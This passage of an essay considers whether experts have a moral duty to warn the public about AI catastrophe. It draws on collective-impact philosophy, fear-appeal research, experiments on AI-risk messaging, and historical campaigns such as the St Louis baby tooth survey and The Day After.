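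Mark Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often have information of this kind, even if it is less exact. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and will print more next month only if he sells over 18,000. The unsold shirts act as a buffer, so sales are very unlikely to come to exactly 18,001. A customer who knows these figures can therefore be almost certain that buying a shirt will not lead Richard to print another.

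Budolfson finds buffers in real markets too. American ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, so a tiny change in the price of beef has little effect on the size of their herds. He compares this to an election in which one candidate has a reliable lead, so a voter has almost no chance of casting the deciding vote. On his account, the most important factor is how far the present total probably is from the point at which something changes.

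His argument greatly affects the case of the 100 experts. The table keeps the number of warnings at 100 and changes only what is known about the number required.

| Number of warnings required | Chance that 100 are enough | Chance that one expert makes the difference | Expected benefit of one warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000, all equally likely | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 lives |
| 91 to 110, all equally likely | 50% | 1 in 20 | 4 million lives |
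| 41 to 60, all equally likely | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 401 to 600, all equally likely | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the legislature requires between 91 and 110 warnings, each one is worth ten times its share of the total expected benefit. If it requires between 41 and 60, the experts succeed together, although no single expert's warning makes a difference. So a speaker cannot work out the value of her own warning by dividing the expected benefit of all the warnings by the number of speakers.

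The last row also raises a question about the group. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) points out that a buffer can give the group as good a reason not to act as it gives the individual. If 100 warnings would fall far short of the required number, it is unsurprising that one of them achieves nothing. The group would need to be much larger, so the useful question for each expert is whether her warning would bring in others.

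People also seldom know where the buffers are. Andrea Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, reports philosopher Brian Hedden's reply that people often don't know the thresholds or how many others will act. Budolfson is right that ignorance does not justify treating every possibility as equally likely. But Hedden's reply is more persuasive for legislation than for buying chicken, because a supermarket orders chicken every week and anyone can study how, while a legislature may consider a major AI law once in a decade.

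Warnings also vary in influence. It makes sense to count chicken sales because the butcher treats them all alike, but a senator may give one witness more weight than a thousand letters.

Warnings may also work gradually, each making the public slightly more worried without making a noticeable difference on its own. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) identifies this as one of Julia Nefsky's two doubts about expected benefit. The other is that the chance of making a large difference may be extremely small.

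Kagan answers the doubt about tiny differences with the example of a thousand people who each control one switch on a torture machine. All the switches together cause agony, though no single one seems to make the victim's pain any worse. Kagan argues that at least one switch must make a perceptible difference. The victim says he is not in pain when no switches are on and says he is when all of them are, so his answer must change at some switch. Likewise, if enough warnings would turn a calm public into a worried one, some warning must change somebody's mind. Nefsky rejects the general argument, but its conclusion is plausible for warnings, because public concern consists of the concerns of particular people, and one warning may well make one of them write to a representative.

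### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help without making a difference, as in the human chain case, as long as the outcome could still fail because too few people act that way. This condition excludes merely joining in when there is no such risk.

Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* retells Nefsky's example of a driver who puts extra coins in a parking meter after she has already paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. She avoids a fine because the meter shows a late enough time, and the extra coins are part of the reason it shows that time. But they do not help, because she was never going to be fined for having too little money in the meter.

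Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) describes two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten-dollar bill, and a third has a quarter. The two bills together buy three bars, and adding the quarter would not buy a fourth. The third passer-by would take part in feeding the hikers, but the quarter would be useless.

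Like the driver with the extra coins, an expert who signs a letter after the legislature has agreed to pass the law can no longer help. Before then, the law might still fail for lack of warnings, so each new one can help. Nefsky's account therefore gives the lecturer a reason to speak even when her warning has almost no chance of deciding the result.

Fanciullo raises a problem with this account. Suppose 10,000 people in a desert need water, and you have a pint to add to a cart. A machine will add either 9,999 pints or none. Your pint cannot relieve anyone's thirst by itself, and nobody would notice it among 9,999 others, so adding it seems pointless. Yet the people may go thirsty because the cart has too little water, which appears to satisfy Nefsky's condition. She could reply that a machine does not perform acts, so if the people go thirsty, it is not because too few people acted. Fanciullo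 then imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to add a pint as a person would be. Your pint would do exactly what it would do if 9,999 people were adding the others, and he finds it implausible that you have a reason to add it only if the others are human.

The example with one machine has a political counterpart. Suppose a single committee chair will decide whether to allow a vote on the law, and will base the decision entirely on a deal with a donor. More warnings would not save the law, even though its supporters may later blame a lack of public support. Whether a warning can help depends on how the decision is actually made, and Budolfson asks the same question about markets.

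Even where a warning could help, the reason to give it may be weak. Nefsky thinks its strength depends on how much is at stake, how large the contribution is and how far the outcome is from being settled. Asker argues that such a reason can be as weak as the expected-benefit reasons it was supposed to improve on. For example, not buying meat may contribute very little if new laws and alternative foods will mostly determine how animals live. If a weak reason to make a tiny contribution is enough for a duty, Asker sees no principled way to deny that a tiny chance of making a difference is also enough.

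Asker's criticism seems right. Nefsky explains why a warning need not be decisive to be worth giving, but a speaker still has to consider how much the warning is likely to contribute. When the likely contribution is very small, a modest burden or a better use of her time can outweigh it.

Kagan shows why giving every participant an equal share of the credit is a mistake. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four people would have been enough. An equal division credits each with five lives, which would seem to justify the fifth person in helping the group even though she could have saved someone else, who then dies. Similarly, a security engineer should not spend a month campaigning for a law that is certain to pass if she could spend it repairing a dangerous model.

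### Warnings that seemed to fail

A warning may have no visible result for years and still turn out to have been necessary. If a legislature acts only after 100 warnings and receives exactly 100, the first made as much difference as the last, even though each of the first 99 looked like a failure at the time.

The comparison with medicine fails here because warnings can add up. One patient's death does nothing to help the doctor revive the next, so 99 failures are good evidence that the 100th attempt will fail. Suppose again that the number of warnings required is equally likely to be any figure from 1 to 1,000, and that 99 have not been enough. Only 901 figures remain possible, so the chance that the next warning succeeds has risen slightly, from one in 1,000 to one in 901.

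That calculation assumes that some number of warnings would be enough. If we begin with a 50 per cent chance that no number would work, 99 failures raise it to only about 53 per cent, but 900 failures raise it to about 91 per cent. A speaker therefore has little reason to increase her doubts about the whole approach until she has failed many times.

It also matters whether each warning adds to the effect of the others. When the same person repeats the same claim to the same audience, it is more like giving a patient another dose of a drug that has not worked.

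According to *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), the philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks that every vote for a winning party helps to cause its victory, even when the majority is so large that the vote was unnecessary, and that the voters share moral responsibility for the result. The article accepts that such votes are causes but questions whether this matters morally. The same doubt applies to warnings. If a law passes in 2030, someone who warned of the danger early may deserve thanks, but that does not show that she had a rescue duty to warn, because her duty depended on what she had reason to expect at the time.

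A speaker also should not assume that every ignored warning has made a later one more likely to succeed. She should be able to point to something that changed, such as a colleague who agreed to speak, a hearing, or a draft bill. Without such a sign, she cannot tell whether the warning contributed.

A late warning can still meet the efficacy condition if the outcome remains unsettled. Nefsky imagines people who can add water to a cart for thirsty men in a desert. She thinks they have more reason to do so if the men's relief depends on how much they add than if a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart whatever they do. A warning about AI would likewise lose its value as a rescue if adequate safeguards were already certain, or if it were too late to prevent the catastrophe.

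Most late warnings fall between those extremes. Nefsky notes that climate change will do serious harm whatever people do, but that lower emissions could make the harm much less severe. An AI disaster that developed in stages would also leave something to save after the first stage. Extinction would leave nothing to save, so a warning about it has to arrive while people can still prevent it.

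## Whether frightening people without a remedy moves or paralyses them

An engineer who warns the public about AI needs the people who believe her to press their representatives to act. Psychologists have long suspected that frightened people who see no way out stop thinking about the danger instead. If so, her warning could make the people who hear it less likely to act.

The suspicion goes back at least to 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published research on how people react to alarming messages. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they found that some people stop paying attention or become hostile to the speaker, while others forget the message, lose interest or decide that the threat is not so serious. A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour, and researchers have run hundreds of experiments on when such messages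 work.

### Witte's model

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte drew several earlier theories together in the extended parallel process model. It describes what a hearer does with a threat in roughly this order:

1. She judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor or remote, she ignores the message.
2. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges whether anything can be done. This is her perceived efficacy. It depends on whether she thinks the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether she thinks she could carry it out (self-efficacy).
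3. If her perceived efficacy is high, she tries to control the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends.
4. If it is low, she tries to control her fear instead. She may deny the threat, avoid the subject or reject the message as manipulation.

*How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* credits Witte with bringing fear back into the theory of fear appeals. The main rival to Witte's model, protection motivation theory, explained people's reactions by how they think about a threat. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* treats the distinction between controlling danger and controlling fear as the core of Witte's model.

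On this model, AI catastrophe is close to the worst subject for a warning. The threat is extremely severe. A voter knows how to email her representative, so her self-efficacy is high, but she doubts that one email will achieve anything, so her response efficacy is low. The model predicts that she will change the channel or decide that the scientists are exaggerating.

This complicates the complaint that a useless warning only causes distress. If a woman calms herself by deciding that the scientists are exaggerating, the warning has failed, but it has not left her afraid for years. A critic who calls warnings both useless and cruel must show that the people who hear them neither act nor manage to put the danger out of their minds.

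### Fear appeals with and without reassurance

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, so about 61 per cent of the people who saw it ended up further in that direction than the average person in the comparison group.

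The researchers then tested two claims about efficacy. The strong claim is that a fear appeal backfires unless it assures people that the recommended response works or that they can carry it out. The weak claim is that a fear appeal without this assurance still works, but less well than one with it.

| Fear appeal | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
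| Without an efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |

The results support the weak claim and count against the strong one. Messages without reassurance had about half the effect of the others, but they still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

The studies compared in the table may also have differed in other ways. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) provides better evidence that the reassurance itself helps. It covers intentions and behaviour, but not attitudes, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. In 19 of these comparisons, the experimenters varied the efficacy information within a frightening message. People who got the reassuring version scored 0.79 standard deviations higher on these outcomes than those who got the other version. That is a large effect, though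 some of the other versions were actively discouraging, which probably widened the gap.

Bigsby and Albarracín also separated the two kinds of reassurance. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the response works and 0.18 when they included no information about this. Telling people that they could carry out the response made no clear difference (0.29 with the information and 0.31 without). If this holds for politics, a link to a representative's contact page will achieve less than a good reason to think that representatives respond.

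But only one experiment in their collection, a 1987 study by Wurtele and Maddux, varied the two kinds of reassurance independently. It tested messages urging women to exercise, with about 40 women in each comparison. The fear appeal did best with no reassurance (1.42) and worst with reassurance about the women's own ability (−0.11). No theory of fear appeals predicts that pattern, and with samples this small it may well be chance.

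Some researchers doubt that fear appeals change behaviour. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute, which Kok and colleagues revived in 2018 by arguing that such messages work only in very rare cases. An earlier analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found an average effect on behaviour of 0.11 across eight comparisons, too small to distinguish from zero. The critics are right that good measurements of behaviour are scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, a frightening flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

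### When the remedy itself is doubtful

A message that omits reassurance may still describe a danger people know how to escape. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung already knows that he could stop smoking, even if the caption doesn't say so. Witte thought that people fall back on experience and earlier beliefs when a message gives them no efficacy information. Few people have any experience of preventing an AI catastrophe, so the average of 0.21 may be too high for AI warnings.

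Experiments that cast doubt on the remedy come closer to testing a warning without one. Smerecnik and Ruiter (2010) told some people that condoms prevent HIV infection and told others that infection is possible "even while using a condom". The fear appeal raised people's intention to use condoms by 0.76 standard deviations with the reassuring text and lowered it by 0.19 with the discouraging text. Each comparison had only 30 people.

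Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons, covering 1,311 people, in which the message cast doubt on the recommended response. The average effect was still positive, at 0.23. In eight comparisons where the message described the response as both unreliable and hard to carry out, the average was 0.17. So even discouraging messages did not generally backfire. Such studies are rare, partly because many researchers think it unethical to make people feel helpless. Researchers may also have written their frightening messages more persuasively than the mild ones, which would make every version look more effective than it was.

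Even these messages recommended some action. A woman who hears that breast self-examination often misses tumours can still see a doctor. Nobody in these experiments was told that a danger was coming and that nothing they did alone would protect them.

The topic of the message matters too. About 80 per cent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, where people can usually do something for themselves. The 11 comparisons about the environment or society, with 2,228 people, had an average effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for similar topics, but they also counted attitudes, which are easier to change than behaviour. These topics are the closest to AI in either collection, because individuals can't solve problems such as a country's air pollution alone.

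I think this evidence is enough to reject the claim that fear without a remedy generally paralyses people. It does not show that such fear changes their behaviour much, and for a danger like AI the effect could be close to zero.

### Experiments on AI warnings

The largest experiments on warnings of AI catastrophe tested a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

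The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. A few headlines can therefore make people take the danger somewhat more seriously, which is some evidence against the idea that people respond mainly by denying it. However, the experiments did not follow people long enough to show whether denial developed later.

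In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in their second they asked about support for AI regulation. Their main text gives no results for these measures because it focuses on distraction. The headlines did not vary in whether they told readers what to do.

Two other studies also measured opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts short readings on AI safety and found a slight rise in concern, too small to rule out chance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard book talk on AI and extinction, before and after the event. Researchers asked how large people thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. People who attend a talk about extinction are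 already unusually interested in the subject, and a change in their opinions doesn't show that they will act, for example by writing to Congress.

The distance between attitudes and action can be large. Tappin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, reports two experiments in which 14,779 people talked with AI models that tried to persuade them. The conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by as much as 19.7 percentage points. Giving people information helped change their attitudes, but there was no sign that it helped change what they did. The experiments tested persuasion by AI, not warnings about it, but they are a good reason not to assume that whatever makes people more worried will also make them act.

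Most people tell pollsters they are concerned about AI, but few join a campaign. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, called this a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund, and said that almost nobody had studied how to close it. In March 2026 the lab reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and said how willing they were to act. On the lab's index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

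Signing a petition is a small political act, but the overall figure doesn't show which harm led people to sign. Nor does a low ranking mean that reading about extinction made anyone less willing to act. These experiments compare one topic with another, so they don't show whether a warning of extinction works better when it comes with a request.

### Whether extinction should lead the message

Campaigners draw different conclusions from this. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it. But they argue that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising the public and that campaigns should begin with harms closer to people's everyday lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They expect the resulting public pressure to make regulation possible.

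Research on fear appeals gives them some support. In 21 comparisons that Tannenbaum and colleagues examined, making a moderately frightening message more frightening had no effect on average (effect size −0.05). The size of the catastrophe may therefore add little to a message that is already alarming. In an experiment by Powell in 1965, men's attitudes changed when the threat was to their families (0.84) but not when it was to the nation (0.01). Each comparison included fewer than 30 men, so this is only weak evidence.

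Some people would join a campaign about present harms but not one about extinction, because they think the arguments that AI could cause extinction are wrong or suspect that talk of godlike machines is marketing.

The other side can cite Hoes and Gilardi. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that their experiments refute the charge that warnings of extinction distract from immediate harms. That reading is fair, and it answers critics who want the warnings to stop. It does not show that a campaign should put extinction first, because a message can leave other concerns intact and still fail to get anybody to act. A better argument for leading with extinction is that it works on some audiences. The campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly.

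Someone with a rescue duty has to consider what people ask for as well as how many act, because only some requests would reduce the danger. Suppose a message about jobs leads six readers in 100 to write to their representative, and a message about extinction leads one. If all of them ask for independent testing of powerful models, the message about jobs is six times as useful. If the six ask only for retraining grants and the one still asks for testing, the message about extinction is more useful, because the grants do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues are probably right about which subjects move people, but their strategy depends on directing public pressure towards rules that also cover the worst dangers.

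Choosing a message because it tests better also raises a question of honesty. A researcher who believes that AI may kill everyone but talks only about jobs has not warned anybody about what she fears. She can begin with jobs, since that harm is real and her audience cares about it. But if she never mentions extinction, her listeners cannot decide for themselves how seriously to take that risk.

### Saying what hearers can do

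A hiker who shouts for help from a mountain should give his position, because that makes his call more likely to work. If a request for political action makes a warning of AI catastrophe more likely to help, a speaker with a rescue duty to warn has a duty to make the request for the same reason. The request takes perhaps a minute of an interview and adds little to the burden of giving the warning.

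Research on fear appeals suggests that a warning would probably work better if it included a request, though nobody has shown this for AI. "AI could kill us all" leaves listeners to work out what to do. "A committee votes next month on whether companies must let independent experts test these models, and your representative sits on it" gives them something to do and a deadline. It may also be easier to get people to act once than repeatedly. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 for messages that recommended a one-time action and 0.21 for those that recommended a repeated one.

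The most useful reassurance may be false. Unlike a doctor recommending a tetanus vaccine, someone who asks people to write to a senator about extinction cannot truthfully say that doing so will prevent it. An engineer who thinks her campaign has about one chance in 1,000 of success would be lying if she promised her audience that speaking up will keep their children safe. She can truthfully say what a proposed law would do, who will decide on it and how many votes it lacks. If she has evidence that letters have changed legislators' minds before, she can mention that too. It is uncertain whether an honest account of a small chance raises perceived efficacy enough to make people act.

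A scientist who understands the danger may not know which law would reduce it. She has no duty to offer a remedy she doesn't have, and inventing one could do harm if people then campaign for a bad law. She can say that she doesn't know and name people who have worked on proposals. Not knowing a remedy is a weak excuse for silence, because fear appeals without reassurance usually had a small effect in the intended direction. An official whose job bars her from campaigning can explain which body will decide without telling anyone how to vote.

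Only people who owe the warning as a rescue have a duty to add a request to it. A company that publishes its safety test results because people have a right to know them need not also organise letters to Congress, and many people would prefer that it not do so.

### An experiment that would settle it

A good test would assign people at random to read one of five things:

- an article on an unrelated subject
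- a warning of AI catastrophe
- a description of an AI safety bill, with a request to contact a representative about it
- the warning followed by the description and request
- the warning, description and request, with truthful evidence that such contact has influenced legislators.

Everyone would then reach the same page, with a form for writing to their representative. If only the groups that received a request got the form, they might write more letters just because they had it in front of them. The researchers would count the letters and ask participants a month later what they had done. They could also offer everyone a second article about AI risk and record who declined it, since Witte's model predicts that frightened people who feel helpless will avoid the subject.

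If people who read only the warning wrote fewer letters than those who read the unrelated article, the strong claim would be right about AI. If those two groups wrote about the same number, but people who read the warning with the request wrote more than those who read the request alone, fear would be useful only when people were also given something to do. If the warning worked just as well without the request, there would be much less reason to say that speakers have a duty to include one.

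Few people write to their representatives, so the experiment would need about 5,300 people in each group, or 26,500 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 4 per cent in the share who do. That is less than twice as many as Tappin recruited. Campaigners have reached far more people with online advertisements. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities saw advertisements for talks by Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group. Urgent instructions to come did better than polite invitations.

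To test whether anyone in power responded, which counting letters would not show, researchers could run the advertisements in randomly chosen congressional districts and compare how the members voted. The House has only 435 districts, so if 20 per cent of members would have backed the bill anyway, the warning would have to raise that to about 32 per cent before the experiment was likely to detect a difference.

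## What earlier warnings of inescapable dangers achieved

The best evidence on whether a public warning can change policy comes from past campaigns, because nobody has run that experiment on Congress. The most informative campaigns concerned dangers that people could do little to escape on their own. Historians can usually establish what happened after such a warning, but it is much harder to know what would have happened without it.

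### Strontium in baby teeth

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand long-term radiation effects* describes how fallout from Nevada blew east towards St Louis, fell with the rain on pastures, and reached children through milk. The fallout contained radioactive strontium-90, which the body stores in bones and teeth as if it were calcium. Only governments could stop the fallout. Parents could give their children less milk, but children needed the calcium, and other foods also contained strontium-90.

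Scientists gave the warning in several forms. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition from more than 9,000 scientists calling for an international agreement to stop the tests. That December a committee of scientists and other citizens in St Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, so that a laboratory could measure their strontium-90. *Harvard University research revives use of decades-old famous St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey* (Munz, 2021) reports that families gave about 320,000 teeth. Sending a tooth protected nobody, but it let families take a small part in the work. The first results appeared in the journal Science in November 1961, and WordDisk's *Baby Tooth Survey* reports that they showed strontium-90 rising steadily in children born during the 1950s.

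In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage to Americans’ health* reports that the average amount of strontium-90 in baby teeth then halved in four years. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, so most of that fall must have come from less of it reaching children. The treaty therefore gave people help that none of them could have got alone.

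Sources disagree about how much credit the survey deserves. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) makes the strongest claim, that the survey ultimately persuaded President Kennedy to sign the test ban treaty. Munz credits it only with speeding up approval. PeaceVoice reports that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, received the results, but also that Kennedy was already seeking a test ban. The strongest claim is therefore probably wrong, since Kennedy didn't need to be persuaded to sign a treaty he already wanted.

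The dates also count against it. The survey's most famous finding is that children born in St Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The UNC article says that the survey's findings, apparently including this one, went to Kennedy and the Senate and led to the treaty. But children start to lose their baby teeth at about six, so the survey could hardly have had teeth from the 1963 group before 1969. Kennedy's advisers could have seen only the earlier, less dramatic results.

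Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* describes how Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University in St Louis, presented the survey's results in Senate testimony supporting the treaty. By then the governments had finished negotiating. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than it needed, so the testimony was probably not decisive either.

The main rival explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. They agreed the treaty nine months later, after years of failed talks. The crisis seems to have influenced mainly the leaders. *Poll Trends*, a compilation of American surveys, puts public concern over Cuba at 31 per cent just after the settlement and above 20 per cent until March 1963. It then declined, and by the time the negotiators met in Moscow that July,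 voters were worried about other things.

Concern about fallout, unlike fear of war, explains why the treaty allowed tests to continue underground, since underground tests release little fallout. Diplomacy explains it too, which makes the causes hard to separate. Underground tests were the hardest to detect from abroad, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty avoided the dispute. Kennedy gave four reasons for the treaty when he announced it: it would reduce tension, free people from fallout, help to stop more countries getting nuclear weapons, and strengthen American security. When discussing fallout, he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones", a phrase that PeaceVoice quotes as a sign of the campaign's influence.

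Most likely, the crisis made both leaders want an agreement soon, and a decade of warnings about fallout made this particular agreement attractive and easy to defend at home. If so, the tooth survey was one of many contributions to the treaty, but nobody can say whether the treaty would have failed without it.

The treaty also left the larger danger in place, as the three governments went on testing underground and building weapons. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the St Louis activists turned to other kinds of pollution and renamed their group the Committee for Environmental Information. A warning can create political pressure that removes the visible part of a danger, such as fallout in children's teeth, but the pressure may then fade before anyone deals with the rest.

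### A hundred million viewers

Twenty years later the danger was nuclear war itself. Early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, some officials said ordinary people could protect themselves from it. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, recommended digging a hole, covering it with a couple of doors and piling three feet of earth on top. Two warnings in the autumn of 1983 contradicted him.

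On October 30 the astronomer Carl Sagan published an article in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. It argued that smoke and dust from burning cities would darken and freeze the planet, an effect now called nuclear winter. According to Powell's *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), Sagan told readers that neither a home shelter nor escape to New Zealand would save them. A box headed "Something you can do" suggested writing to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell finds the gap between the problem and the remedy striking, though it is hard to see what better remedy a magazine could have offered.

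On November 20 the ABC network broadcast The Day After, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and its effects on the nearby town of Lawrence. About 100 million Americans watched it. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, an agreement by both countries to stop adding to their arsenals, hoped it would bring them recruits. One group had prepared an advertisement with a telephone number viewers could call for advice on writing to Congress. But according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception, ABC refused to show the advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. Most viewers therefore saw something close to a warning with no request to act.

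Opinions about policy barely changed. Television Quarterly (1984) reported a survey of viewers in Kansas City, which is destroyed in the film. Support for US policy on nuclear defence fell from 52 per cent before the film to 49 per cent afterwards, while the share who would vote to re-elect Reagan rose from 44 to 47 per cent. If the pollsters asked different people each time, they would have needed over 2,000 in each survey to be confident that a three-point change was not due to chance. Three national polls found no significant change in how people saw the threat of nuclear war or their chances of surviving one.

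Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening. They also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. They found that the film had neither changed views of nuclear arms nor mobilised a new movement. The one surprise was that it helped Reagan, which they interpreted as people rallying round the president.

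Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, give a different picture because they asked people about their feelings and intentions, two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt less able to prevent a nuclear war through their own political actions, thought they were less likely to survive one, and were less keen to survive it. But they were also more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

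This is hard to reconcile with Witte's model, which predicts that intentions to act should not rise as perceived efficacy falls. The model's defenders could reply that forming an intention takes no effort, and the evidence on behaviour from Crossen and colleagues supports that reply. The survey also cannot show how much of the change the film itself caused. Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched it, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the weeks of publicity. Everyone had heard about the film, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

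In a smaller study, *When Imagination Defies Television* (1985), Steyaert set out to test whether fear without a remedy would make people less willing to act. Steyaert gave 63 undergraduates questionnaires before and after the film. Those who watched it felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while those who did not became somewhat more favourable towards nuclear warfare. These changes in attitude among a small group of students do not show that the film made anyone passive.

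Psychologists and broadcasters had expected much worse. Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, and doctors cleared their diaries for the following day. Overpeck reports that the helplines received few calls. Thousands of people rang the White House, but ABC received only about 1,000 calls.

One reason the film changed so few opinions may be that earlier warnings had already changed them. By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans told pollsters they supported a freeze, so there were few left to persuade. Powell averaged polls asking whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable, and found that the share who thought so peaked at about 40 per cent in 1982 and was slightly lower in 1983. The polls used different questions and covered different periods, so a small change between two years means little. But they suggest that many Americans already feared nuclear war before the film.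 Its failure to change opinion is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a warning that most people have not heard before.

### The president's copy

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on October 10, before the public saw it, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed" (Reagan 1983, *Diary Entry*). In *The Day After*, an article on the film's influence, Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including Reagan's viewing of it, "led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". If Craig is right, the film reached 100 million people but may have worked as a warning mainly through its effect on Reagan.

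The rest of the diary entry makes this harder to believe. Reagan concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", which was already his policy. In another *Diary Entry* (1983), two days before the broadcast, he called the film anti-nuclear propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" to show why the government must carry on as before. He had said in a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before seeing the film, that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody must ever fight one.

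The White House took the film seriously. In a memo titled *The Day After*, Hopkins (1983), the director of its Office of Policy Information, expected the film to have a significant effect on public opinion. He recommended that Reagan speak on television for five minutes immediately before it, and drafted the speech. He also warned supporters of Reagan's policy not to belittle the film or deny that nuclear war was possible. In the event, George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared on ABC after the film and said it showed why the United States needed its deterrent.

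So a warning can influence officials without changing mass opinion, because officials can respond to a public reaction that never comes. Here they acted on what they thought voters would feel, and were already preparing their answer more than two weeks before most voters had seen anything. The immediate result, though, was a publicity campaign for the existing policy. Overpeck finds no noticeable short-term effect on Reagan's foreign policy. New American missiles went to Europe as planned, and more than a year passed before the United States and the Soviet Union resumed arms talks.

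Reagan's attitude to the Soviet Union did become more conciliatory over the following months, but the film is only one of several possible explanations. In early November a NATO exercise called Able Archer had alarmed the Soviet military, which seems to have feared that it was cover for a real attack. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the Soviet reaction was on the president's mind during his trip through Asia that month. On November 18 Reagan attended a briefing on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he called "a most sobering experience". The same day he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that someone ought to tell them none was coming. The treaty that removed American and Soviet medium-range missiles came only in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power.

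The film may well have made Reagan more receptive to all this. It is the only one of these influences that he described as depressing him, and a president's mood can matter. But even if the film changed policy through Reagan, that would not show that the public needed to see it. He watched a tape in private, just as Iraq's prime minister read a private letter about the Mosul Dam. Someone who thinks that warnings should go to officials could cite his diary. However, he might never have watched a film that only officials were going to see, and his diary entry mentions the broadcast date, the unsold advertising and the possible benefit to the anti-nuclear movement. Officials pay attention to a warning partly because the public will hear it, so the effect of warning officials is hard to separate from the effect of warning the public.

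### Aerosols and the ozone layer

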